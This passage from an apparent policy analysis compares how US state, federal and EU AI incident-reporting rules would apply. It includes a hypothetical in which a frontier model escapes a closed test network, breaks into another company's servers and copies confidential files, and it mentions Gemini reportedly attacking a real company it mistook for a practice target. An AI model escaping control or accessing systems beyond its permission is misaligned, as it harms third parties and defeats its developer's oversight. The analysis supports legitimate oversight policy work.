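2. The federal document must contain reporting standards substantially equivalent to California's or stricter, and its purpose must be to assess, detect or reduce catastrophic risk. It need not require reports to California.
3. A developer that wants to follow the federal standard declares this to Cal OES.
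4. California then treats the developer as complying with the state's reporting rule to the extent that it meets the federal one.
5. If the developer breaks the federal standard, it also breaks SB 53.
6. The arrangement lasts until the developer withdraws its declaration or Cal OES revokes the regulation, which it must do if the federal standard no longer qualifies.

A guidance document can qualify, so Cal OES would not have to wait for Congress. Commerce could publish suitable reporting guidance, and California law would then require any developer that chose to follow the guidance to comply with it.

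Under preemption, Congress decides whether California's rule survives, and the state can't restore it if federal officials stop enforcing theirs. The equivalence clause leaves that decision with the state. If a large developer reported a month late under a federal rule that Cal OES had designated, California's Attorney General could still seek a fine of up to $1 million under SB 53. Under the FRONTIER Act's July text, he could sue only if he had opted in to the federal scheme, and a lawsuit by the US Attorney General over the same violation would suspend his suit.

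Moran's bill would be the most interesting candidate for designation because it leaves state law standing. It has a shorter deadline than SB 53 and mostly wider triggers. But it might not cover an injury caused by a malfunction, such as a wrong insulin dose, if the model was not trying to evade anyone. Its limits on how reports can be used would also make it difficult for California to prove that a developer had broken the designated standard. Cal OES would have to decide whether the bill was close enough to "substantially equivalent", and whether the agency could manage without receiving the reports itself.

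### One escape under each proposal

Suppose a large developer tests the hacking skills of an unreleased frontier model on a closed network. The model escapes, breaks into another company's servers and copies confidential files. Nobody is injured, the model copies no weights and it hides nothing from its developer. At 09:00 on Monday 7 June 2027, the developer learns all this and cuts the model off. The table assumes that each proposal has become law as drafted and covers the developer.

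| Rule or proposal | Must the developer report? | Latest time | Recipient |
|---|---|---|---|
| California, New York and Illinois, existing laws | No | None | None |
| EU Code of Practice, existing | Yes, if the breach is serious | 12 June | AI Office |
| OpenAI's change to SB 53 | Only if the legislature also makes the conduct reportable | 22 June, if the 15 days stay | Cal OES |
| AI Incident Reporting Act | Very probably | 14 June | Secretary of Commerce |
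| FRONTIER Act, July text | Probably, as a loss of control | 10 June, 09:00 | Under Secretary of Commerce; state attorneys general who opt in |
| Lieu's shutdown bill | No known duty | None | None |
| Senate duty-of-care draft | Unknown; no text | Unknown | Unknown |
| Anthropic's draft | Probably not, if it copies SB 53's definition | Unknown for developers; 72 hours for evaluators | Department of Commerce |

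Moran's bill excludes behaviour that a test was designed to elicit, so the developer could argue that its test was designed to elicit hacking. But the exclusion applies only if the test alone produced the behaviour and the model would not do something similar in public use. The clause on dangerous abilities has no such exception. If the model's abilities could seriously threaten important software, the developer might have had to report them when its tests first revealed them, before the escape.

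Under the FRONTIER Act, the developer could argue that it never lost control, because it stopped the model as soon as it checked what the model was doing. This narrow reading of loss of control is less persuasive when the model has been acting on another company's servers without anyone knowing. It would be more persuasive if the model had stayed under observation and mistaken a real company for a practice target, as Google says Gemini did. A developer facing a fine of up to $1 million a day would probably report in either case.
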